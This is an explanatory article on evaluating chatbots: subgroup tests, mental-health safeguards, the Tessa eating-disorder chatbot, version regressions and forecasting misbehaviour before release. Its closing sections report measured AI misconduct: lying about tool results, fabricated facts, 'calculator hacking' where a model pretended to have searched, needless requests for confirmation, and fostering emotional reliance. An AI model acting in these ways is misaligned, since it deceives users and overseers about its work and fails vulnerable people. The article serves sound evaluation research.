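The smaller group gets much worse service, but this lowers the average by only 0.9 points. Nobody would notice that in a random test of 400 conversations, where the standard error is 2.5 points. About 20 of the conversations would come from the smaller group, and about seven of those would succeed instead of ten. If the group then grew to 20% of conversations, the average would fall to 47.2% even though the chatbot hadn't changed, and the team would have no test result to explain the fall.

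### People in distress

Some groups need their own test even if they are very small, because a bad reply could seriously harm them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
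| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. In the second row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, asked outside experts to review them, and ran a detection system on production traffic. Signs this rare are hard to count. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.12% + 0.10% = 0.22% of all users, and almost half of them would be false alarms. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, and warns that its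 estimates may change materially.

OpenAI also expanded the standard tests it runs before each release to cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Emotional reliance includes an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that between the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health.

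These gains are probably larger than the improvement for a typical user in distress. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which put the August model at a disadvantage. From production traffic, OpenAI estimates that bad replies fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance.

Clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the newer model than from GPT‑4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls these clinicians independent, but it set up the network they came from, and members of that network also helped write ideal replies. Their review is therefore only a partial check. It would be stronger if outside researchers chose the conversations and ran the tests.

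The improvement did not hold completely in the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares three versions of the default model on the same tests.

| Share of acceptable replies | August 2025 | October 2025 | GPT‑5.1 Instant, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

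In an A/B test, GPT‑5.1 Instant also seemed slightly worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on mental health, though statistical confidence was low for both. The offline tests use difficult and typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, so their results can change in a different direction from results in ordinary use.

The August model's score for emotional reliance is 51% in the October document and 69% in the November one, although both are for the same version. The measurement must have changed, so only scores from the same document are comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning.

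#### When the conversation gets long

People in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours, and a test with one message and one reply won't show how it treats them by the end. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admits that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

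A fixed script also can't respond to what the chatbot says, as a real person would. Before releasing GPT‑5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI therefore introduced tests in which a simulated user continues the conversation and tries to get a bad reply. In these tests, the share of acceptable replies on self-harm fell from 92.0% with GPT‑5.2 Instant to 91.1% with the new model, though OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its online tests. Among the models that reason longer before answering, the share rose from 95.5% for GPT‑5.2 to 97.7% for GPT‑5.4.

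This score is a share of messages, and a long conversation gives the chatbot many chances to fail. If 97.7% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, the chance that all 30 replies in a conversation are acceptable is 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more than half of such conversations would probably have none. A team should still report the share of conversations with at least one bad reply alongside the share of bad replies. It should also check the simulated users against real transcripts, because if they are too polite or too direct, the test could miss the slow deterioration it is meant to find.

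The GPT‑6 Astra card, from September 2026, adds conversations that reveal a harmful intention only when read as a whole. It also covers users under 18 separately, in six categories that include emotional reliance and eating disorders. OpenAI reports gains over the previous model in all six.

### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), shows what can happen when a system and its intended audience both change. A team co-led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built it to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version they tested could give only replies that people had written in advance. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team chose this design because AI was not ready for these users.

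In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could generate new replies. The following spring, NEDA decided to close its helpline after more than 20 years and told its volunteers it would begin to "pivot" to Tessa. NEDA later said that people had conflated two separate decisions, and that it had never meant to suggest Tessa could replace human contact. The announcement still directed people who might once have called the helpline, some of them already ill, to a chatbot designed for prevention.

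Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in May 2023. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline within 24 hours. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that the shutdown came less than a week after NEDA announced the plan to replace its helpline staff.

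Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that the generated replies were part of a systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract covered them. NEDA's head, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Their public statements don't settle the dispute. Even if Cass was right about the contract, the earlier study couldn't show that the new replies were safe, because it had tested a system that couldn't produce them.

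The prewritten script may have been a problem as well as the generated text. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said that this reply came from the script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

The advice in either case would seem ordinary to most people and might well have passed a general test of health information, but it could encourage the illness in someone with an eating disorder. A test for a particular group therefore needs its own prompts and its own definition of a bad reply, and people who know the group should help write that definition.

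### Building a test for each group

A team should choose which groups to compare before it looks at the results. Good candidates are groups that have grown quickly, people who could suffer serious harm from a bad reply, and people who write or talk differently from those in the old tests. The team should also include a few combinations, such as dialect with age. But a long list will produce false alarms. If a team compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one apparent gap by chance even if the chatbot treats everyone equally.

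For most groups, the team can recruit volunteers and give them a goal to pursue in their own words. The Oxford scenarios are a useful model because they contain more detail than the task requires, so the participant has to decide what to mention, as a patient would. The team should run a small pilot first, since unclear instructions can look like a failure of the chatbot. Testing the chatbot on people in a crisis would be wrong because it may harm them, so for this group the team has to rely on past conversations, simulated users and review by clinicians.

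Simulated users can cheaply try many more conversations than volunteers can, and are useful for finding problems that people can then confirm. Before relying on their scores, the team should run the same tasks with people from each group and compare the success rates. Seshadri and colleagues found the largest discrepancies for AAVE and Indian English speakers, so a simulator that resembles one group may be a poor substitute for another. The researchers also recommend using several models as simulators.

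The minimum sample depends on the gap that the team wants to detect. If two groups have success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations that each group needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives the team an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. n is about 306 for the gap between 50.6% and 39.4%, and about 126 for the larger gap between 50.6% and 33.4%. The same formula works for failure rates. Distinguishing the 1% and 6% failure rates of groups A and B in the earlier example takes about 210 conversations from each group.

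If each person has several conversations, results from the same person tend to be similar, so the team needs more conversations. The usual correction is to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With four conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 398 conversations per group instead of 306, which takes about 100 people per group.

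When a team tests for rare, serious failures and sees none in n conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So 300 conversations without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. A random sample would need about 200,000 users to include 300 with signs of suicidal planning, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, so a team has to deliberately select conversations from groups this small. It then has to report those results separately, or weight them by the group's real share before adding them to an average.

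For each group, the report should give the number of people and conversations, the failure rate with its margin of error, and the most common kinds of failure. The report should mark a group with too few people as "not enough data". If the team merges that group into a larger one instead, readers may wrongly assume that the chatbot has been shown to work for the smaller group.

### Group tests and sensitive data

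A reasonable objection is that a company can't compare groups of users without knowing things about them that it shouldn't know. A record of customers' ethnicity or mental health could harm them if it leaked or if the company used it for another purpose.

Much of the testing doesn't need such a record. Seshadri and colleagues asked volunteers to report their own race, dialect and age, and a company can do the same without connecting the answers to customer accounts. It can also group real conversations by language, length or subject, though a label such as "possible suicidal intent" is sensitive even if nobody asked the user for it. The company can count these labels without attaching them to accounts, and limit access to the conversations.

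Another method is to change one detail in an otherwise identical conversation. In a test in the GPT‑5.4 system card, the user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, then makes a request such as asking for a fairy tale. A grader looks for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the replies. OpenAI can run this test on more than 600 prompts without knowing any user's gender. But the test only measures how the model responds to the name, so it can't show whether men and women describe their problems differently and get worse help as a result. The Oxford study found that kind of failure by testing people.

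Testing with volunteers doesn't show what share of the chatbot's actual users belong to their group, so a company that collects no personal data may not know how much that group's failures add to the overall failure rate. The company can still find out whether the chatbot fails that group, because the failure rate within a group doesn't depend on the group's size.

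## Comparing a new version with the old one

When developers have an update ready, they run the old and new versions of the chatbot on the same prompts and compare the scores. The average score can rise or hardly move while many individual replies get worse. In the Apple study *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) tuned two generations of the open model Llama on a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Llama 1 got 72.7% of the items right and Llama 2 got 72.9%. Yet Llama 2 gave wrong answers to some items that Llama 1 had got right, and these made up 10.3% of the test. Gains on other items offset these losses.

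### Negative flips and McNemar's test

A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a team runs both versions on 1,000 items, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The old version gets 800 of the 1,000 items right and the new one 840. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers, divides the 60 negative flips by all 1,000 items, which gives 6%. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide by the 800 items the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. Published rates are directly comparable only if the studies used the same definition.

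To find out whether the 4-point gain could be luck, the team can use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 840 items on which the versions agree. If neither version is better, the other 160 should split about evenly between gains and losses. With b items lost and c gained, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 100)² / 160 = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, but a value of 10 or more only about 0.16% of the time. So the new version is almost certainly better on average for prompts like these.

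Running both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive. If the team had given each version a different set of 1,000 prompts, the same two scores would have produced a statistic of only 5.4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test.

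In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) adapt the test to look only for deterioration. They calculate the exact chance of at least b losses among b + c flips if each flip were equally likely to go either way. They wanted to know whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also damage it. One such method lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points, and they calculated that a drop that consistent would arise by chance about once in 59,000 times. With enough items, they could detect drops of 0.3 points.

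They also recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, which let them shorten one benchmark by almost half. This makes sense for a compressed copy of the same model. It is riskier for an update with new training, because the training may break items that never flipped before.

McNemar's test compares the number of gains with the number of losses and treats every item as equally important. A version that gained 60 items and lost 60 would score zero, even if the gains were trivia questions and the losses were questions about medicines, so the team still has to read the lost items.

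### False flips

A chatbot's replies vary between runs, so some flips occur even if nothing has changed. Suppose both versions give a good reply to a prompt 80% of the time. If the team runs each version once, the chance that the old one passes and the new one fails is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. With 1,000 such prompts, two identical versions would show about 160 negative flips and about 160 positive ones.

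Teams often try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. Kübler and colleagues explain that this doesn't fully work because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling at the same time. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, which can then change everything after it.

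The simplest safeguard is to run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. If it gets 45 items right in the first run and wrong in the second, most of the 60 losses in the example could be noise. The 4-point gain could still be real, because noise produces positive and negative flips in equal numbers.

To tell whether a particular item has got worse, the team needs repeated runs of both versions. If good replies fall from 10 out of 10 to 3 out of 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good versions would differ that much only about 0.3% of the time. A fall from 9 to 7 is very weak evidence of a change. Sheng and Lu describe a 2026 method by Cacioli that formalises this comparison, using an index that psychologists developed to judge whether one patient has really changed. Repeating every item takes many runs, so a team can run them all once and then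 repeat only those whose results flipped. It should count only the new runs, since it chose the items because their first results looked bad. This shortcut misses any item on which the new version got worse but passed the first time by luck.

Many flips are not noise. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five models from OpenAI's GPT‑3.5 family label comments as toxic or non-toxic. To measure the models' certainty, they ran each comment 20 times with some randomness. In 63.8% of the negative flips, the model had given the same label every time.

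### The 2023 study of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4

In July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT‑4 had got worse, and a study from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to prove it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. They set the temperature to 0.1 and added no system prompt. The first version of the study covered maths problems, sensitive questions, writing code and visual puzzles. A revised version added a second maths task, an opinion survey, a medical licensing exam and questions that require several Wikipedia passages.

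| GPT‑4's score | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying primes, first version (primes only) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from composites, revised version | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that passes as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes once other text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions requiring several passages | 1.2% | 37.8% |

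The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% attracted the most attention. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always replying "prime" and zero by always replying "composite". They tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT‑4 had gone from almost always guessing "prime" to almost always guessing "composite", while GPT‑3.5 had moved the other way. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task.

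Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar objection to the code test. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the automatic judge could not run it, and the first version of the study hadn't checked whether the code was otherwise correct. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accused the study's readers of confusing capability with behaviour. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long initial training, they argue, while later and cheaper training changes which of them it displays in response to a prompt. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version of GPT‑4 scored higher than the earlier one, though 50 problems are too few to be sure of an improvement.

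The revised test used equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT‑4's score still fell from 84% to 51%. The apparent contradiction may come from the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT‑4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30, which made that shortcut useless. The March version may therefore have identified the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. It handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 correctly, but in one example it did not identify 3 as a factor of 4,323.

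The June version had also largely stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4, even though the prompt told it to think step by step. This mattered for the questions about happy numbers. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Asking for steps raised GPT‑4's score on these from 27% to 84% in March, but only from 32% to 35% in June. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that behaviour had changed, but the study can't show whether a different prompt would have brought the reasoning back.

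The claim that GPT‑4 had become less capable doesn't hold up against this criticism, but the same prompt could still suddenly give very different results. GPT‑3.5 changed 27% of its answers to the opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. On the medical exam, GPT‑4's score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The negative flip rate must therefore have been between 4.2% and 8.2%. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that users had a real problem, because a capability is of little use to someone whose prompt no longer brings it out.

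### Why prompts and software break

Developers usually write a prompt by trial and error and keep whatever works best on the current version, but the next version may behave differently. Ma and colleagues tried four prompts on two collections of comments and treated every pair of their five models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the cases. On general internet comments, a prompt with detailed instructions scored 94% with one model and 73% with a later one. A prompt with two examples did better on the later model. Overall, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. Even when an update improved accuracy, it made at least one correct label wrong 87.9% of the time.

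The accuracy figures for the general comments are a weak guide to performance because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the models. Separate results for toxic and non-toxic items are more informative. In the other collection, which contained discussions from the software site GitHub, 42.5% of the items were toxic, but they accounted for 90% of the negative flips. The updates had mostly made the models miss toxic discussions, which is the worse mistake for a moderator.

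Software that processes a chatbot's replies can break even when the replies are correct. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT‑4's March version answered one question correctly but in a format the surrounding program could not read, so the user would have seen an error message. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar problems across versions of Claude, including one that wrote JavaScript instead of Python and one that wrapped its output in extra data. The study was small and manual, and its evidence for unannounced changes is weak. Code from one model passed a test one day and failed it the next, which ordinary variation between runs could explain. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends automatic format checks and, where the provider offers it, keeping the application on a dated version of the model so that the team chooses when to switch.

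Graders can fail for the same reason, since they also use prompts. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right, and Llama 3 got 21.8% wrong that Llama 3.1 had got right. A different prompt led to much higher percentages in nearly every family of models.

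### Reducing negative flips

Developers who can train the model can also train it to keep getting right what the old version got right. Echterhoff and colleagues work with adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit a general model to one task. They first train an ordinary adapter for the old model and another for the new one, then train a copy of the new adapter further on the same texts. At each token, this training pulls the copy towards the new model's predictions if the copy predicted the token correctly, and towards the old model's if it didn't.

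| | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary update | Negative flips, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Text completion, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| School maths, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| School maths, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The best result is a 41% cut in negative flips. Part of it comes from higher accuracy, since a version that makes fewer mistakes overall tends to make fewer where the old one succeeded. But mistakes fell by only 24%, so the method probably also protected old successes. It works best when the two versions are about equally good. When the old model is very weak, as Phi 1 was at maths, copying it does harm. The method also cannot handle an update that changes how the model divides text into tokens, and the new version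 may inherit the old one's biases.

Sheng and Lu try to predict which prompts will flip, so that a team can send those prompts to the old model. They studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and code, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same reply helped more often. No signal worked best for every update, and one of the coding tests had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few to rank the signals reliably. A team would also have to keep the old model running, so for now the approach suits a few high-risk uses better than a whole chatbot.

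Some updates cause more regression than others. *ReCatcher* (2025), which tests models that write Python, found that merging a coding model with a general one made the code worse by up to 18% on measures such as logical correctness. A company that rents its model usually can't choose how the provider updates it, and may not know that an update has happened.

### Detecting an update that nobody announced

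An outside customer can detect a change by comparing two samples of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from the API and from a reference, which can be a public copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. They measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. If the model hasn't changed, a reply from the API should resemble the reference replies as much as it resembles other replies from the API. The distance between the samples is

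average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the API − 2 × average similarity between them.

A shuffling test like the one described for MAUVE shows how large a distance chance would produce.

Gao and colleagues deliberately changed models, for example by compressing them or adding a watermark. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of these changes, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. They flagged 11 services, when chance would explain less than one. Each test cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

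A customer who ran this test every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year. Confirming each alarm with a second, independent test would reduce that to about one, but a real change would have only a 60% chance (0.774²) of setting off both tests at the first attempt. Since a real change usually lasts, the customer could still catch it on a later day.

Later methods make regular testing cheaper or harder to evade:

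- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the API with a reference model that the tester runs locally. It aims to use few queries that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them and answer with a better model.
- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. Hourly queries revealed 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers, with 34 of them affecting open-weight models. The threshold was very strict, so small changes may have gone unnoticed. Two of the providers declined to share details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly.
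- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change in the model greatly alters the output, then queries those repeatedly. In tests on known changes, it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that used text alone.

Such tests can also reveal when a service sells a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's replies for GPT‑5 and GPT‑4o mini differed statistically from OpenAI's own. According to the paper, passing doesn't prove that a service provides the model it advertises, because the result covers only the prompts in the test.

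A detected change isn't necessarily for the worse. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a coding test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A customer who gets an alarm should therefore run their own quality tests before changing anything.

### A protocol for comparing versions

The team should run both versions in the same week, with the same grader and with the settings, tools and software that users will get. The grader shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. The items should come from three places:

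- a random sample of recent prompts, with at most one per user, to estimate the average;
- a separate sample for each group that the team has decided to test;
- a regression suite of essential tasks and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a suite whenever the model, the prompt template, the search method or the main documents change.

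To cover longer conversations, the team also needs to replay real ones through the new version.

The number of items depends on the smallest difference the team wants to detect, d, and on the share of items that flip in either direction, f. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.85 × f / d².

If 16% of items flip, as in the example, the team needs about 785 items to detect a 4-point difference and about 3,140 to detect a 2-point difference. The formula in the previous section, which assumes separate samples, gives about 1,440 items per version for a 4-point difference.

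Each version should answer every item three to five times. The team then averages each version's results on each item and tests the differences between the two versions' averages, because five replies to one prompt are not five independent items. Comparing the old version's runs with each other shows how many results are likely to flip from noise alone. For the most dangerous prompts, such as those about suicide, even five runs are too few.

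The team should break down the gains and losses by group, language and topic. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 items in the example came from group B, which lost 12 items and gained 2. Its success rate would have dropped by 20 points while the overall average rose by 4. If the two versions were equally good for group B, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 80 under an exact version of McNemar's test, so the team should test more prompts from group B before release.

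A rule against all negative flips would block almost every update, including most good ones. Instead, the team should decide in advance what will stop a release:

- a dangerous reply that the old version didn't give and that appears again in new runs;
- a failure on an essential task, including output that the surrounding software can't read;
- a possible loss for any tested group that exceeds a limit the team has set;
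- several repeatable flips with the same cause, even if the average has improved.

The third rule refers to a possible loss because a small sample can easily miss a real one. With 300 prompts from a group and 16% of them flipping, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so even if the two versions score the same, the new one could be 4 points worse for that group. If the limit is 3 points, the team needs about 700 prompts to rule out a larger loss, or it can run an A/B test first.

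## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

Comparing two versions on the same items shows which does better, but not how often the new one will fail in use. To estimate that before release, a team can take real conversations with the old version, delete the last reply and have the new version write its own. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. Their study is good evidence of how well the method works because they recorded forecasts for one ChatGPT model and later checked them against its actual behaviour.

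### The five steps

1. Draw random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions of the grader for each kind. The share of replies that a grader marks is the forecast.
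5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close each forecast was.

If a grader marks 40 of 200,000 replayed replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies. The graders have to stay the same after release, because a team that could adjust them then could make almost any forecast look accurate. But a grader that misses some kinds of harassment will miss them both before and after release, so the forecast can match the measured rate while both are too low.

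### The test on GPT‑5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT‑5.4's use in March. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT‑5 Thinking did the grading, and for those nine it also read the graded model's written reasoning.

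The researchers compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One was that each rate would be the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To convert scores on these prompts into rates in ordinary use, the researchers fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) for each category, relating the three earlier models' scores to their actual rates. They could do this for nine categories, all of them disallowed content.

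For GPT‑5.4, they publicly registered three hypotheses: that the replay would be more accurate than the previous rates, that it would be more accurate than the hard prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, around the time the model was released. After improving the replay software, they filed new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors in the data for the simpler forecasts, both of which had favoured the replay.

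Their score measures how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p, and K failures in N replies, it is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce an advantage for the replay at least as large as the one observed.

| | Against the previous rates | Against the hard prompts |
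|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

There is therefore only modest evidence that replay forecasts rates better than hard prompts do. The final p-value, 0.0469, is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from only nine categories. Williams and colleagues made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes, and say that the result should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts made at the time of release did not meet the threshold.

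### Forecasting the direction of change

A simpler question is whether a kind of failure will become more or less common. Nine categories of failure and three model changes give 27 cases, and in 13 of them the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the replay was right in all five. Two equally good methods would split five disagreements that unevenly about 6% of the time, according to an exact McNemar's test. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT‑5.4, and the other nine involved models that were already in use before the researchers made their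 forecasts.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. This is a problem in practice because a team can't know before release which rates will change a lot, only which ones the replay forecasts will. In the published figures, the replay forecast that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and it got the direction right in 10. Both mistakes were for GPT‑5.2. In one, the replay forecast that help with violent crime would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

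### Forecasting the rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Some forecasts for GPT‑5.4 were much worse.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT‑5.2, actual | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, actual |
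|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But it also forecast that the new model would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often than GPT‑5.2, and the rate instead rose by a factor of 2.5. A team that relied on this forecast would have missed an increase that could harm vulnerable users.

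Overall, the replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. The weaker result in those 9 isn't surprising, because last month's rate is already close when little has changed, and the replay introduces errors of its own.

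The average score also depends heavily on a few categories. The replay's advantage on lying about tools almost exactly offset its disadvantage on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. With so few influential categories, the test could easily miss a real advantage for the replay. A team can't use the previous rates to predict a change, so if it wants a warning it needs another method, even if both methods are equally accurate on average.

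### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, GPT‑5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.4 lists this as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations from the period.

No grader could have counted calculator hacking before GPT‑5.1's release because nobody had defined it. Williams and colleagues later had GPT‑5.1 continue old conversations between users and GPT‑5, then ran an automated audit of the new replies. They report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. This is an important advantage over a fixed test set, because the new model can produce a failure that the old conversations don't contain. But it is a single success, achieved after the fact with a fairly common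 behaviour, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

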